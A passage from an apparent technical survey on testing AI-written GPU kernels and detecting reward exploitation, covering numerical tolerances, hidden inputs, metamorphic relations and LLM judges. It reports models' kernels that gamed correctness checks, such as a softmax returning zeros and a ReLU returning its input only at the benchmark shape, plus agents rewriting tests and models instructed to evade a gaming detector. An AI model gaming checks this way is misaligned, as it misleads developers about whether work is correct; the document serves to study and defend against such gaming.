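where λ is a constant that depends on how high the probability must be.

Zhang and colleagues use the simpler estimate ε√*N* to justify the tolerance in KernelBench-Verified. With ε = 1.19×10⁻⁷ and a million terms it gives

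1.19×10⁻⁷ × √10⁶ ≈ 1.2×10⁻⁴.

They label this ε as 2⁻²⁴, but the value they use, 1.19×10⁻⁷, is 2⁻²³, which is twice as large. The correct value, 2⁻²⁴, would halve the estimate to 6×10⁻⁵. The mistake has little effect on their argument, because they expect several chained sums and functions such as exp to bring the total error to about 6×10⁻⁴. That exceeds a tolerance of 10⁻⁴, so they chose 10⁻³.

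Higham and Mary's bound depends on the absolute values of the terms. When positive and negative terms cancel, the result shrinks but the rounding error does not, so a correct kernel can have a very large relative error. *Measuring the Checker* (Du, Luu et al., 2026) shows this effect on a sum over 4,096 terms. Mixed-sign inputs scaled up by 300 pushed a correct kernel outside KernelBench's 10⁻² tolerance. Much larger inputs of a single sign stayed within it, because the output and the allowance rtol·|*y*| grew along with the error. More extreme inputs therefore do not by themselves make a test stronger.

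### A softmax that returns zeros

One KernelBench problem applies softmax to rows of 393,216 columns. The outputs in each row sum to one, so they average 1/393,216, or about 2.5×10⁻⁶. For a kernel that returns zero everywhere, a typical element at the 10⁻² setting gives

|0 − 2.5×10⁻⁶| = 0.0000025 ≤ 0.01 + 0.000000025.

The kernel passes because the allowance is about 4,000 times the correct answer. Longer rows have smaller outputs, which makes the test weaker. Du and colleagues calculate that the check can miss an error of up to 39% of the correct value at 64 columns, and up to 2,500 times the correct value at 393,216 columns.

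In *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?*, Agarwal, Garg and Singhal (2026) found two model-written kernels that had passed this way. One applied softmax to separate chunks of 1,024 columns, so each row summed to 384 instead of 1. It had a measured speedup of 1.741, and they treated it as their best result for two days. The other wrote only 0.3% of its output and had a measured speedup of 283. They investigated that one because no kernel limited by memory speed could be so much faster. KernelBench's static cheat detector missed both because it checks for forbidden library calls, and these kernels made none. The models had not been trained against the benchmark, so the exploits arose from ordinary sampling.

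An all-zero output passes four of the first 60 KernelBench problems at a tolerance of 10⁻² and two of them at 10⁻⁴. KernelBench-Verified's changes would not catch it on the softmax problem, because tripling the inputs raises the largest output only to about 8×10⁻⁶, far below the tolerance of 10⁻³.

Agarwal and colleagues instead measure error relative to the size of the whole output:

‖*x* − *y*‖ / ‖*y*‖ < 0.02,

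where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared elements. An all-zero output gives exactly 1 on the left, however small the correct values are. Since this measure can average away a large error in a few elements, they also limit the largest single error to 5% of the largest reference value. Two further checks compare how much of the output the kernel filled and test known properties, such as softmax rows summing to one.

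### A ReLU that returns its input

The ReLU kernel with the reported 374-fold speedup passed for a different reason. It returns its input unchanged, which is correct for any number that isn't negative, and the test inputs were all between 0 and 1. The error was exactly zero, so the kernel would have passed even with a tolerance of zero. Each trial used 1.6 billion numbers, but more random trials from the same range would not have revealed the fault. For an input of −0.7, the reference gives 0 and the kernel gives −0.7, an error 700 times the 10⁻³ allowance.

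The kernel returned its input only when the tensor was 4,096 by 393,216, the shape used in the benchmark. For any other shape it computed ReLU correctly, so it would also have passed tests at other shapes.

Test inputs between 0 and 1 can also hide unintentional mistakes. A softmax kernel that doesn't subtract the largest input before taking exponentials still passes, because exp(*x*) cannot overflow when *x* is below 1.

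### Four choices that create blind spots

The softmax kernel exploited the tolerance, and the ReLU kernel exploited the input values. A tester also has to choose the tensor shapes and the number type.

| Choice | Common setting | What it can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Input values | Uniform between 0 and 1 | A missing step that matters only for negative or large numbers |
| Shape | One fixed shape per problem | Faults in the code for leftover rows or columns |
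| Number type | One type, often 32-bit | Overflow or lost accuracy in 16-bit arithmetic |
| Tolerance | The same for every operation | Errors that are small beside the allowance but large beside the answer |

Du and colleagues measured these gaps by making small changes to correct kernels for 188 KernelBench problems. They counted 7,384 faulty versions, each failing on at least one input that the correct kernel passed. KernelBench's original check missed 16.9% of them. It missed only 8.7% of arithmetic faults, such as a plus sign changed to a minus, because random inputs expose those almost everywhere. The check also missed 22.9% of faults at the edges of tensors, 27.8% of synchronisation faults and 78.6% of precision faults, such as keeping a running total in 16 bits.

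The last figure matters for a gate that combines checkers because Volta also ignores lowered precision. Adding a numerical test to Volta's proof catches lowered precision only if the tolerance is tight enough to expose the lost digits.

Testing a kernel with a second number type is difficult because coarser formats need looser tolerances. The 16-bit format bfloat16 keeps only 8 significant binary digits, so a single rounding can change a value by 0.4%. *MKEvolve* (2026) reports that for chains of bfloat16 operations, every fixed tolerance either rejected correct kernels or missed faults. Later operations can also hide an earlier error. *MKEvolve* therefore checks each intermediate result against its own tolerance. This works only if the kernel exposes those results, but many fast kernels merge operations to avoid writing them to memory.

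### KernelBench-Verified's hidden inputs

Zhang and colleagues test every kernel on four versions of the problem's standard inputs:

- The unchanged inputs check ordinary correctness.
- Inputs multiplied by 3 can expose overflow and rounding errors that build up over large values.
- Inputs multiplied by 0.01 can expose underflow and division by very small numbers.
- Inputs multiplied by −1 can expose skipped steps for negative numbers.

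A kernel that fails on any version counts as incorrect. The team first runs the reference on each version and drops those that produce errors or non-finite numbers. This removed 2 of 1,000. Speed and memory measurements still use the standard inputs.

Negation caught the most failures, and only about 30% of those also appeared under a rescaled version. The rescaled inputs tended to expose honest mistakes. For example, one group normalisation kernel computed the variance as the mean of the squares minus the square of the mean, a formula that loses accuracy when the two numbers are close. Its error was below 10⁻⁴ on the standard inputs, 0.236 on the tripled inputs and 0.089 on the smallest.

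The hidden inputs clearly affected GPT-5.5's speedup only on single operations. On chains of operations, the faster TF32 reference lowered the speedup from 1.67 to 0.88, and the hidden inputs lowered it by a further 0.03.

The team also counted how many of the 250 problems each change affected. A problem counted as affected by the hidden inputs if at least one of the seven models had a kernel that passed the standard test but failed a hidden one. It counted as affected by the baseline if at least one model's speedup fell by half or more. The hidden inputs alone affected 29 problems (11.6%), 26 of them single operations. The baseline alone affected 53 (21.2%), and both affected 6.

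Average speedup is a poor measure of a correctness test, because catching a faulty kernel that was already slow hardly changes the average. Du and colleagues instead ran KernelBench-Verified's protocol on their collection of faulty kernels. It detected 8.5 percentage points more faults than the original check. The hidden inputs accounted for 4.0 points, and reducing the tolerance from 10⁻² to 10⁻³ accounted for 4.5. The gain from reducing the tolerance does not apply to KernelBench's current 32-bit setting, which is already stricter at 10⁻⁴.

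All four versions have the same shape, so they cannot test code that runs only at other sizes. When the standard inputs are all positive, the values within each version also share one sign, so the test can miss a fault that appears only when a tensor contains both positive and negative values. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a model could learn to anticipate four fixed transformations.

### A stricter tolerance and a higher speedup

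Zhang and colleagues also scored every model at a tolerance of 10⁻⁴. On single operations, most models solved fewer problems but appeared to write faster kernels.

| Model | Solved at 10⁻³ | Speedup at 10⁻³ | Solved at 10⁻⁴ | Speedup at 10⁻⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 99% | 0.90 | 83% | 1.25 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 95% | 0.46 | 71% | 0.85 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 96% | 0.32 | 72% | 0.64 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83% | 0.85 | 83% | 0.85 |

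The average speedup rose because of selection bias, not because the kernels got faster. The average includes only solved problems, and the stricter tolerance removed problems with large sums, such as layer normalisation and softmax, where the models' kernels tended to be slower than PyTorch. GPT-5.5's figures imply that the 16 problems that dropped out had an average speedup of about 0.16 or less, so their kernels took at least six times as long as PyTorch on average.

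A benchmark can avoid the bias by reporting the share of all problems on which a model's kernel is both correct and faster than the reference. A stricter tolerance can lower that share but never raise it. In training, the same tolerance would discourage the policy from using fast summation orders that round differently from PyTorch's.

The ε√*N* estimate makes it plausible that the 16 rejected kernels were legitimate, but a kernel with undisclosed lower precision could also fail at 10⁻⁴ and pass at 10⁻³. The comparison therefore does not prove that 10⁻³ is the right setting.

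### The Correctness Illusion study

In *The Correctness Illusion in LLM-Generated GPU Kernels*, Sarkar (2026) varied the shapes, number types and tolerances together. The study used 24 kernels, 15 correct and 9 with a planted fault. Sarkar based the faults on documented mistakes by language models, such as a missing square root or a matrix multiplication that overwrites its running total instead of adding to it.

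For each kernel, a program generated random test cases from a description of the valid shapes, including awkward sizes such as 1, 3 and 7. It ran 30 cases for each kernel in both 32-bit and 16-bit arithmetic. The reference computed each answer in 64-bit arithmetic and rounded it. Each operation and number type had its own absolute tolerance. The test rejected all 9 faulty kernels and passed all 15 correct ones. After one more faulty kernel and one more correct kernel were added, the results were the same on five types of GPU.

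The main limitation is that Sarkar planted the faults. The perfect score shows that the method can find these nine mistakes, but not how often models make them or whether the method would catch a kernel that a policy had optimised to pass it. Fifteen correct kernels are also too few to establish that false rejections are rare.

The contrast with ordinary benchmarks also needs care, because the fixed-shape check in Sarkar's study must have been looser than KernelBench's for at least one fault. Sarkar reports that the check passed all nine faulty kernels, and attributes some of those passes to a loose absolute tolerance. One of the faults drops the factor of ½ from GELU, an activation function, and so doubles every output. For an input of 0.5, the kernel returns 0.69 instead of 0.35, an error that even KernelBench's 10⁻² tolerance would catch.

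Biberstein, Devietti and Naik (2026) provide better evidence about real kernels in *The Output-Space Hypothesis*. They examined 6,988 AI-written kernels that numerical tests had marked correct. Their tool, Dirigo, uses the Z3 solver to check whether any input makes the kernel and the reference disagree at a given position in the output. It found bugs in 600 kernels (8.6%). Of these, 374 broke the rules of GPU programming, for example through data races, and 226 computed the wrong function. For each of the 226, the team ran the original kernel on a concrete input and confirmed an error well above the tolerance. Many of the 600 are near-duplicates, but they span 68 of the 100 tasks.

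### When to change the inputs and when to tighten the tolerance

A numerical test catches a fault only if the error on a tested input exceeds what the tolerance allows. To catch more faults, a tester can choose inputs that make the error larger or tighten the tolerance.

Detecting one of Sarkar's softmax faults requires different inputs. A softmax kernel often loads each row into a block whose length is a power of two and fills the unused places with −∞, because exp(−∞) = 0 adds nothing to the sum. The faulty kernel fills them with 0, so each unused place adds exp(0) = 1. For the row (0, 0, 0) in a block of four, the correct outputs are 1/3 each, but the faulty kernel divides by 4 and returns 1/4. A row of 256 leaves no unused places in the block, so the fault doesn't change the output and no tolerance can expose it.

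*Test-Input Generation for Tensor Programs* (Sarkar, 2026) measured the effect on two kernels with faults of this kind. Tests at widths of 128, 256 and 512 caught neither. Tests at widths of 1, 3 and 7 caught one faulty kernel in every run and the other in 62% of runs, and rejected none of 16 correct kernels.

More extreme inputs can make tests reject correct code. When Sarkar added very large, very small and non-finite inputs, the tests caught 99% of faulty runs but also rejected 94% of correct ones, because they failed any output containing NaN (the code for an undefined result), even when the reference produced NaN too. Du and colleagues rebuilt the Correctness Illusion fuzzer from its description, using inputs whose magnitudes spanned six powers of ten. Their version rejected correct kernels 107 times because of ordinary rounding. It may be harsher than the original, whose default inputs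 lie between −10 and 10.

Detecting precision faults requires a tighter tolerance. A rounded constant or a 16-bit running total causes a small error on nearly every input, so testing more inputs from the same range mostly repeats that error.

Some faults can be exposed by either a tighter tolerance or different inputs. In one kernel that Dirigo caught, a loop ended one step early and added up only half of a column. The next operation was GELU, which is almost flat for large negative inputs. On the benchmark's random inputs, the full and half sums were both large and negative, so GELU turned them into nearly zero. In 400,000 simulated outputs, the largest difference was 5×10⁻⁴. A tolerance of 10⁻⁴ might have exposed the fault, but it would also have rejected some legitimate kernels. An input with a positive sum would have produced an error larger than any reasonable tolerance.

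### Tolerances that follow the computation

Developers tend to loosen tolerances over time. Shi examined the histories of 11 open-source kernel libraries and estimated that developers loosened tolerances about 2.5 times as often as they tightened them. In vLLM, a test with atol and rtol both at 0.5 missed a memory fault that corrupted outputs.

One alternative is to learn the tolerance from correct kernels. *Operator-Aware Mixed-Precision Tolerance Calibration for Tensor Kernels* (Sarkar, 2026) takes the 95th percentile of a correct kernel's errors and multiplies it by 1.5. For one 16-bit attention kernel, this reduced the tolerance from 0.05 to 0.000023. Across seven faulty kernels, detection rose from 73.2% to 82.4% of runs, and false rejects rose from 0 to 20 out of 1,882.

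Shi's results suggest that such tolerances transfer poorly. When Shi applied the same rule to kernels from three libraries, the rule rejected 31% to 41% of later correct runs. Rounding error depends on the input, so a tolerance learned on ordinary inputs can fail on others. For the backward pass of RMSNorm, a common normalisation step, correct kernels needed a tolerance of 0.00625 on random inputs and 0.125 on rows with values close to zero, where the division magnifies rounding errors.

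The reference can also be less accurate than the kernel being tested. For one element of an RMSNorm gradient, the true value was 0.00146491. The kernel returned 0.00146484, but the 16-bit PyTorch reference returned 0.0018158, which is 24% too high. A test against that reference rejected the more accurate answer. Computing the reference in 64-bit arithmetic avoids this.

Shi's tool, numoracle, calculates a separate error limit for each output element from the actual input. The tester writes a short version of the computation that states where the kernel may round and to which format, and the tool tracks how large the error could become at each step. It leaves the order of additions open. On 13 kernels from the three libraries, numoracle caught 116 of 124 planted faults, while four fixed tolerance rules each caught between 59 and 83. It raised no false alarms in 33,960 runs of correct kernels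 on each of two GPUs.

Shi tried 400 ways of setting fixed tolerances for the kernels from one library. The settings that kept false alarms to 1% on every group of inputs caught at most 31 of 53 faults, while numoracle caught 50.

The check takes about 83 times as long as the kernel, but this is only 5 to 14 milliseconds on the faster GPU, far less than an equivalence proof takes. Its guarantee against false alarms assumes that rounding errors average zero, an assumption that fails on some structured inputs, such as tensors of identical values. The assumption makes the error limit grow more slowly. Shi also offers a mode without it, which has wider limits and catches somewhat fewer faults.

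A developer who used numoracle as a training gate would have to choose the permitted roundings before seeing the kernel, as with LARK's trust boundary. The fixed list may reject a legitimate kernel that rounds somewhere the developer did not foresee.

### The dispute over varying shapes

Zhang and colleagues deliberately kept input shapes fixed in their tests because they thought testing other shapes would measure how general a kernel is instead of how well the model optimised it. They give the example of a GPT-5.5 kernel that merges several operations over 64 channels. Because the number 64 is written into the code, the compiler can unroll the loop and keep intermediate values in fast registers, and the kernel runs 2.2 times as fast as PyTorch. It would give wrong answers for more than 64 channels, but expert programmers specialise kernels in the same way. Two language-model judges called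 this kernel a hack, and the team overruled them.

*Kernel Contracts* (2026) takes the opposite position. Offering a kernel as matrix multiplication implies that it works for all positive sizes, so a test should include shapes that the model has not seen. When Shah and Shrestha audited 2,638 model-written kernels that another system had accepted, 18.1% of those they could test at other shapes failed. Their count includes kernels that would not run, which is less dangerous than returning wrong numbers.

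The disagreement is mostly about what the task requires. If a company will run a kernel at only one size, a fault in the code for leftover columns has no effect, and supporting other sizes may make the kernel slower. If the kernel is meant to replace a PyTorch function for general use, the same fault will corrupt someone's results. When a benchmark gives the model one shape and doesn't state whether others matter, either reading is possible, and the model has every incentive to choose the narrower one.

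A developer can settle the question by listing the supported shapes in the task and requiring an error for any other shape. The test must then try varied values at every listed shape, including the one used for timing. The ReLU shortcut appears only at the benchmark's exact shape, and the softmax padding fault appears only at widths that leave part of a block unused, so a test that varied only the values or only the shapes would miss one of them.

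## Metamorphic tests

A numerical test needs the correct output for every input, and for kernels the reference supplies it. A metamorphic test needs only a known relation between outputs. For ReLU, one such relation is

ReLU(*x*) − ReLU(−*x*) = *x*.

A tester can check a ReLU kernel without computing ReLU separately by running the kernel on 0.7 and −0.7 and confirming that the first output minus the second is 0.7. A kernel that returns its input unchanged would give 0.7 − (−0.7) = 1.4 and fail.

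### New tests from tests that passed

*Metamorphic Testing* (Chen, Cheung and Yiu, 1998) introduced the method as a way to reuse tests that a program had passed. Testers usually ignored these tests because they had revealed no fault. Chen and colleagues assumed the program was still faulty and used each passed test to build new ones that might expose the fault.

One example is a program that finds the shortest path between two points in a network. On a large network the answer is hard to check because there are too many paths to compare. But if every connection runs both ways, the distance from *a* to *c* must equal the distance from *c* to *a*. The faulty program in this example returns 34 for the distance from *c* to *a*. Running it again on the return journey and on the two legs through an intermediate point *b* exposes the error.

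The method can also help when the answer is easy to check. In another example, a program solves three linear equations and returns (0, 0, 1/3), which satisfies all three. The program has a fault in how it picks the next row to work on, but the fault does no harm with the equations in that order. Swapping the second and third equations cannot change the solution, yet the program then fails to find it. Substituting the first answer back into the equations would not have revealed the fault.

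Chen, Kuo and colleagues (2018), in a review that is also called *Metamorphic Testing*, define a metamorphic relation as a necessary property of a function *f* that links two or more inputs and their outputs:

*R*(*x*₁, …, *x*ₙ, *f*(*x*₁), …, *f*(*x*ₙ)), with *n* ≥ 2.

"Necessary" means that the property follows logically from the definition of *f*. To test a program *P*, the tester runs it on source inputs, uses the relation to construct follow-up inputs, runs *P* on those, and checks whether the relation holds for *P*'s outputs. A correct program can violate the relation only through rounding error, so any violation that rounding cannot explain proves that *P* is wrong. A program that satisfies the relation may still be wrong.

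### Transformed inputs with and without a reference

KernelBench-Verified and Sarkar also test kernels on new inputs, but they run the reference on each input and compare its output with the kernel's. *Racer* (2026), which presents a tool for finding kernel bugs, calls this differential testing. A metamorphic test compares the kernel's outputs only with each other. It therefore works when the reference is slow, inaccurate or missing, but it can pass a kernel that is wrong in a consistent way.

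Metamorphic relations can also cover conditions other than the input values. *Racer* describes kernels that depend on uninitialised memory. This memory often contains zeros during testing, so the kernels pass, but nothing guarantees zeros in production. A tester could run a kernel twice on the same input, with different values left in that memory, and require the results to match within rounding. The same test would expose a kernel that copies an answer the reference left in memory.

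### Softmax in full

For inputs *x*₁, …, *x*ₙ, the *i*th output of softmax is

*s*ᵢ(*x*) = exp(*x*ᵢ) / (exp(*x*₁) + … + exp(*x*ₙ)).

For the inputs (0, 1, 2) the outputs are about (0.090, 0.245, 0.665). Three properties are easy to state without computing any of these numbers:

- **Shift:** adding the same constant *c* to every input leaves the outputs unchanged. Each exponential is multiplied by exp(*c*), which cancels from the fraction. The inputs (10, 11, 12) therefore give the same three outputs.
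- **Permutation:** reordering the inputs reorders the outputs in the same way. The inputs (2, 0, 1) give (0.665, 0.090, 0.245).
- **Sum:** the outputs add up to one.

The sum property involves a single run, so under the 2018 definition it isn't a metamorphic relation. Testers can still use it in the same way, because it needs no reference.

A kernel that returns zero everywhere satisfies the shift relation, because its outputs never change, and the permutation relation, because reordering zeros has no effect. It fails only the sum check, but it fails that even on the long rows where it passed a numerical test.

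Adding the sum check is still not enough. A kernel that writes 1/*n* in every position ignores its input completely and satisfies all three properties. So does a kernel that doubles every input before applying softmax. Excluding these two takes a relation about how strongly the outputs respond to the inputs:

- **Raising one input:** adding *c* to *x*ₖ alone multiplies the ratio *s*ₖ/*s*ⱼ by exp(*c*) for every other position *j*.

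Raising the first of the inputs (0, 1, 2) by 1 gives (1, 1, 2). The ratio of the first output to the second should rise from 0.368 to 1, a factor of *e* ≈ 2.718. The constant kernel keeps the ratio at 1, and the kernel that doubles its inputs multiplies the ratio by *e*² ≈ 7.39.

| Wrong kernel | Shift | Permutation | Sum | Raising one input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Returns zero everywhere | Passes | Passes | Fails | Fails (0/0) |
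| Returns 1/*n* everywhere | Passes | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| Doubles the inputs first | Passes | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| Omits the division | Fails | Passes | Fails | Passes |
| Applies softmax to separate chunks of a row | Passes | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Fills unused places with 0 instead of −∞ | Fails | Passes | Fails | Passes |

The strength of a set of relations depends on which wrong functions it excludes. The first two relations exclude three of these six kernels, the sum check excludes a fourth, and the last relation excludes the other two.

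The set of relations is now complete for softmax, meaning that only softmax satisfies all of them for every input. When all the inputs are zero, the permutation relation makes all the outputs equal. Raising the inputs one at a time to their final values then fixes every ratio *s*ₖ/*s*ⱼ at exp(*x*ₖ − *x*ⱼ), and the sum fixes the scale. But a test checks the relations on a limited number of inputs, so a kernel that behaves differently on other inputs can still pass.

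Rounding also limits how large *c* can be. Adding 100 is useful because exp(100) is too large for a 32-bit float, so the test exposes a kernel that doesn't subtract the largest input first. With 10⁸, the test would reject correct kernels, because the inputs 0, 1 and 2 would all round to 10⁸ and a correct kernel would return 1/3 for each.

### Choosing relations and measuring their strength

Testers derive relations from the definition of the task, as above, or from a mistake they suspect. For example, the row-swapping test targets errors in row selection, because reordering the equations may force the program to make different choices. *How Effectively does Metamorphic Testing Alleviate the Oracle Problem?* (Liu, Kuo and colleagues, 2014) cites earlier work which found that good relations make the program run very differently on the source and follow-up inputs.

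A tester can measure the strength of a set of relations by planting faults in a correct program and counting how many the relations expose. Liu and colleagues did this with five Java programs and 4,733 faulty versions of them, each containing one automatically generated fault. Students with no experience with the method had three hours of training, then up to 90 minutes per program to write relations. They produced 99 valid ones in total.

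Some faults crash the program, and any test can detect those. Liu and colleagues therefore measured how much of the remaining gap the relations closed:

*M* = (*n*(relations) − *n*(crashes)) / (*n*(oracle) − *n*(crashes)).

Here *n*(relations) is the number of faulty versions that the relations detected, *n*(crashes) is the number that random tests detected through crashes alone, and *n*(oracle) is the number that the same random tests detected with the correct program as an oracle. A value of 0 means that the relations detected no more faulty versions than crashes alone did, and a value of 1 means that they detected as many as the oracle did.

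Of the 99 relations, 19 closed at least 90% of the gap on their own, while 14 closed less than 10%. On average, three to six randomly chosen relations were enough to close 90%, depending on the program. Choosing relations of different kinds helped further. Four experienced assessors each grouped similar relations for every program, which produced 20 cases. In 14 of these, taking at most one relation from each group gave significantly better and more consistent detection than choosing at random.

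The relations also exposed three real faults in two of the original programs before the team planted any. These faults are better evidence than the planted ones that the method finds mistakes people make. Neither result involves a program optimised to satisfy the relations.

### From programs to judges

A judge that scores essays also has an oracle problem, since nobody can state the exact score an essay should receive. But people can often state how a change to the essay should affect the score. For example, turning paragraphs into bullet points without altering their meaning should not change a score for factual accuracy.

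Akter, Shihab and Sharma (2026), in *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests*, use this idea to look for reward exploitation. Their Evaluator Stress Test creates five variants of an output *y* with a different format but the same content. They may remove headings or turn paragraphs into bullets, and their length stays within 5% of the original. It also creates five variants that keep the format and alter the content, by paraphrasing or extracting the main points. If *J* is the judge's score, the two sensitivities are

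Δ(format) = *J*(*y*) − average *J* of the format variants,

Δ(content) = *J*(*y*) − average *J* of the content variants.

The test then calculates

*G* = Δ(format) / (Δ(format) + Δ(content) + ε),

where ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. It flags the output if *G* exceeds 0.6, a threshold chosen on labelled examples. In one example, a clear summary received 8.1 out of 10 from the judge and 7.9 from people. Its sensitivities were 0.08 for format and 0.15 for content, so *G* was about 0.35 and the test did not flag it.

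The formula has a weakness when the content variants score higher than the original. The judge gave a repetitive answer full of bullets and headings 8.2, while people gave it 5.1. Its format sensitivity was 0.31 and its content sensitivity was −0.12, which gives *G* ≈ 1.63, although Akter and colleagues state that *G* lies between 0 and 1. The test correctly flags this answer, but if the format sensitivity were 0.10 and the content sensitivity were the same, *G* would be about −5 and the answer would pass.

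### The semantic validity audit

A change in score means little if the new format also changed the meaning. Akter and colleagues therefore audit each variant with two models. One scores how similar the variant is in meaning to the original, and the score must exceed 0.85. The other estimates the probability that each text follows from the other, which must exceed 0.7 in both directions. For summaries, the variant must also preserve more than 80% of the key names and entities.

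About 94% of format variants and 92% of content variants passed the audit. When people checked 100 samples of each type, they agreed in 87% of cases that the meaning was the same. The false alarm rate was 6.2% with variants that passed and 18.3% with format variants that failed. Stricter thresholds lowered the false alarm rate to 3.1%, but they also lowered recall, the share of real exploits that the detector flags, from 78.6% to 71.3%.

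The audit also creates a problem for the content variants. A good judge should give a paraphrase with the same meaning the same score as the original, so Δ(content) should be close to zero for honest work. *G* then depends on the ratio of two small numbers, and a judge's slight preference for headings could trigger the test.

### What the reported accuracy measures

Akter and colleagues report results for conventional reinforcement learning and for language models. The reinforcement learning results cover 15 environments, including Atari games and simulated robots, and five training algorithms. Three experts labelled 2,156 episodes and found exploitation in 21.3% of them. The reported precision, the share of flagged episodes that contained exploitation, was 78.4%, and recall was 81.7%. At those rates, the system would catch about 375 of the 459 exploits, miss 84 and raise about 103 false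 alarms.

These figures provide little evidence about metamorphic testing. They come from six detectors used together, and as Akter and colleagues describe them, none changes an input and runs the policy again. Two of the detectors compare the reward with performance on the true objective, which a developer usually cannot measure during training.

The language-model results are more relevant. The team fine-tuned Llama 3 models, which are now old, against two judges on four tasks, including summarisation and answering questions with citations. People labelled 1,200 outputs. The headline figures are 74.2% precision and 78.6% recall, but these match the best of the eight combinations of task and judge, which was summarisation with GPT-4 as the judge. The paper elsewhere gives overall figures of 71.7% and 75.2%, which fit the eight results much better.

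These figures also come from a combination of detectors. The three detectors are the stress test, one that tracks whether the judge's scores still agree with human scores, and one that looks for correct answers with invalid reasoning. Removing the stress test lowered the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, from 0.734 to 0.694.

On its own, the stress test caught 76.4% of exploits that depended on format, but only 14.2% of confident fabrications, 11.7% of answers that agreed with the user to flatter them, and 18.3% of invented citations. These last three kinds of exploit don't depend on format, so reformatting the answer does not change the judge's score. The detector that compares the judge with people caught 67% to 71% of them, but it needs human scores.

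### Relations for a particular judge

A judge may also respond wrongly to features other than format, and the correct response depends on what the judge measures. For example, adding relevant detail to a summary should lower its score for concision but may raise its score for coverage. *SANE* (Ludwick and Hsiao, 2026) uses a language-model agent to write metamorphic relations for each judge from its instructions, code and sample inputs.

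In one of SANE's tests for a toxicity judge, the agent takes a neutral passage about a neighbourhood energy programme and adds a sentence that belittles a residents' group without swearing. The relation is

*s*(new) ≥ *s*(original) − ε,

where ε allows for random variation in the scores. A judge that gives every text the same score would satisfy it, just as the all-zero kernel satisfies the shift relation. SANE therefore needs other tests alongside it, and its general requirements include a check on the range of scores that a judge uses.

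A generated test can itself be wrong, so Ludwick and Hsiao check three things: whether the relation suits the judge's purpose, whether the new text makes the intended change, and whether the relation applies to that particular pair of texts. The probability that a test is valid is the product of the three success rates:

0.812 × 0.708 × 0.987 ≈ 0.57.

The middle step was the least reliable, as about 29% of the texts didn't make the intended change.

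On five judges, which assessed faithfulness, fluency, coherence, professionalism and toxicity, SANE produced 77 valid groups of tests, 31 of which found at least one fault. The Judge Reliability Harness, an existing tool with a fixed list of relations, produced 21 valid groups, 10 of which found faults. The fixed relations worked well where they applied. For coherence, three of the harness's four groups found faults, compared with four of SANE's eleven.

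Ludwick and Hsiao also ranked 11 models by how often they satisfied the faithfulness relations and compared the ranking with the models' accuracy on human-labelled examples. The rank correlation was 0.852 for SANE and 0.100 for the fixed list. This is the best evidence that SANE's relations measure something useful, because people supplied the labels. The fault counts are weaker evidence because they depend on a panel of GPT-5.2 judgments about which tests were valid.

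Other work tests judgments of logic and code. *LGMT* (2026) uses 20 types of relation from formal logic to check whether models give consistent answers about what follows from a set of premises. Six models gave inconsistent answers on some of its 3,091 sampled groups of questions, and were particularly sensitive to changes in the symbols or the conclusion. *Foundation Models as Oracles for Refactoring Correctness Detection* (2026) applies metamorphic testing to models that decide whether a rewritten program still behaves like the original. Across 226 cases, its six transformations add harmless material to the original program, such as a comment, an import or an extra variable. A developer could use similar changes to test a judge of kernels.

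### What a failure shows about exploitation

If the relation is valid, a failure proves that at least one of the outputs is wrong, but not which one or why. For example, the softmax kernel that fills unused places with 0 fails the shift relation because of an ordinary programming mistake.

The uncertainty is greater with a judge, because it is the judge that fails the test. Suppose an answer deserves 0.8 with or without bullets, but the judge gives it 0.8 with bullets and 0.5 without. The judge scored the original correctly and underrated the plain version. But the format sensitivity is 0.3, so if the content sensitivity is 0.1, *G* is 0.75 and the stress test flags the answer as an exploit. Akter and colleagues' proof that a high *G* implies an inflated score depends on the unstated assumption that the judge does not underrate the reformatted version.

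The same ambiguity arises when the relation concerns a policy's behaviour. Akter and colleagues argue that if a small change to a simulator's physics removes an agent's high reward, the agent was exploiting a bug, but it may equally have learned a legitimate skill that doesn't transfer.

Tappler, Lopez-Miguel and colleagues (2025), in *Rule-Guided Reinforcement Learning Policy Evaluation and Improvement*, treat such failures as weaknesses in generalisation. They extract rules from a trained policy, such as when Pac-Man should go north, and use symmetry to derive the matching rules for other directions. They then force the policy to follow the derived rules. If its reward rises, the policy had failed to generalise the original rules to symmetric situations. The extra run helps explain the failure, but it relies on the reward being a good measure.

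A failure is therefore a reason to investigate a piece of work. To show exploitation, a developer also needs evidence, such as a human rating or a comparison with the reference, that the score exceeds the work's real value.

### Training on the relations

If the relations are part of the reward, the policy will learn to satisfy them. This is harmless if the relations fully specify the task, as the full set for softmax does, and the tests cover enough inputs. With only the shift, permutation and sum checks, a policy rewarded for speed would have a strong incentive to output 1/*n* for every element, which passes all three checks and is fast because the kernel doesn't read its input.

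Relations about format leave far more room for exploitation, because they don't test whether the content is true. A policy that loses reward for padding its answers with headings could keep the reward by confidently stating false claims in plain paragraphs, which the stress test rarely detects.

Akter and colleagues tested deliberate evasion by giving models a description of the detector and instructing them to keep exploiting the judge while keeping their scores stable under the changes. The detector's recall fell from 78.6% to 68.7%, and its false alarm rate rose from 5.1% to 12.3%.

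A developer can keep some relations out of training and use them only for audits. When the stress test used three types of change that had not been used to develop it, such as reordering sentences, its F1 score fell only from 0.734 to 0.709. This result shows that the test does not depend on one particular set of changes, but no policy in the experiment had trained against the original ones. A policy that learned to withstand the training relations might also withstand those kept for audits.

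## Language models as judges

A judge reads the work, so it can find exploits that don't show up in the outputs. The ReLU kernel that returned its input unchanged passed the standard test, but anyone who reads its code can see that it never replaces negative numbers with zero at the benchmark's shape.

A language model judge can read an agent's code and notice that the agent rewrote a failing test, stored the expected answers in its program, or relied on a pattern that holds only in the test data. Comments and action logs may give evidence of the agent's intent. The judge can also object to a kernel whose output matches the reference exactly, such as one that skips the computation because the reference always returns zero.

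A language model judge's verdict does not prove whether exploitation occurred. The verdict depends on the information the judge is given, the prompt's definition of exploitation, and the model used as the judge.

### What a judge receives

Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2026) gave the judges in *EvilGenie* only the problem statement and the agent's final code. They prompted the judges to check whether the code reads the test files, hard-codes outputs or recognises particular test cases. Each judge returns one verdict on exploitation and another on whether the solution is a "heuristic", meaning it handles many inputs without solving the general problem. It also gives its confidence, an explanation and the lines of code that support its answer.

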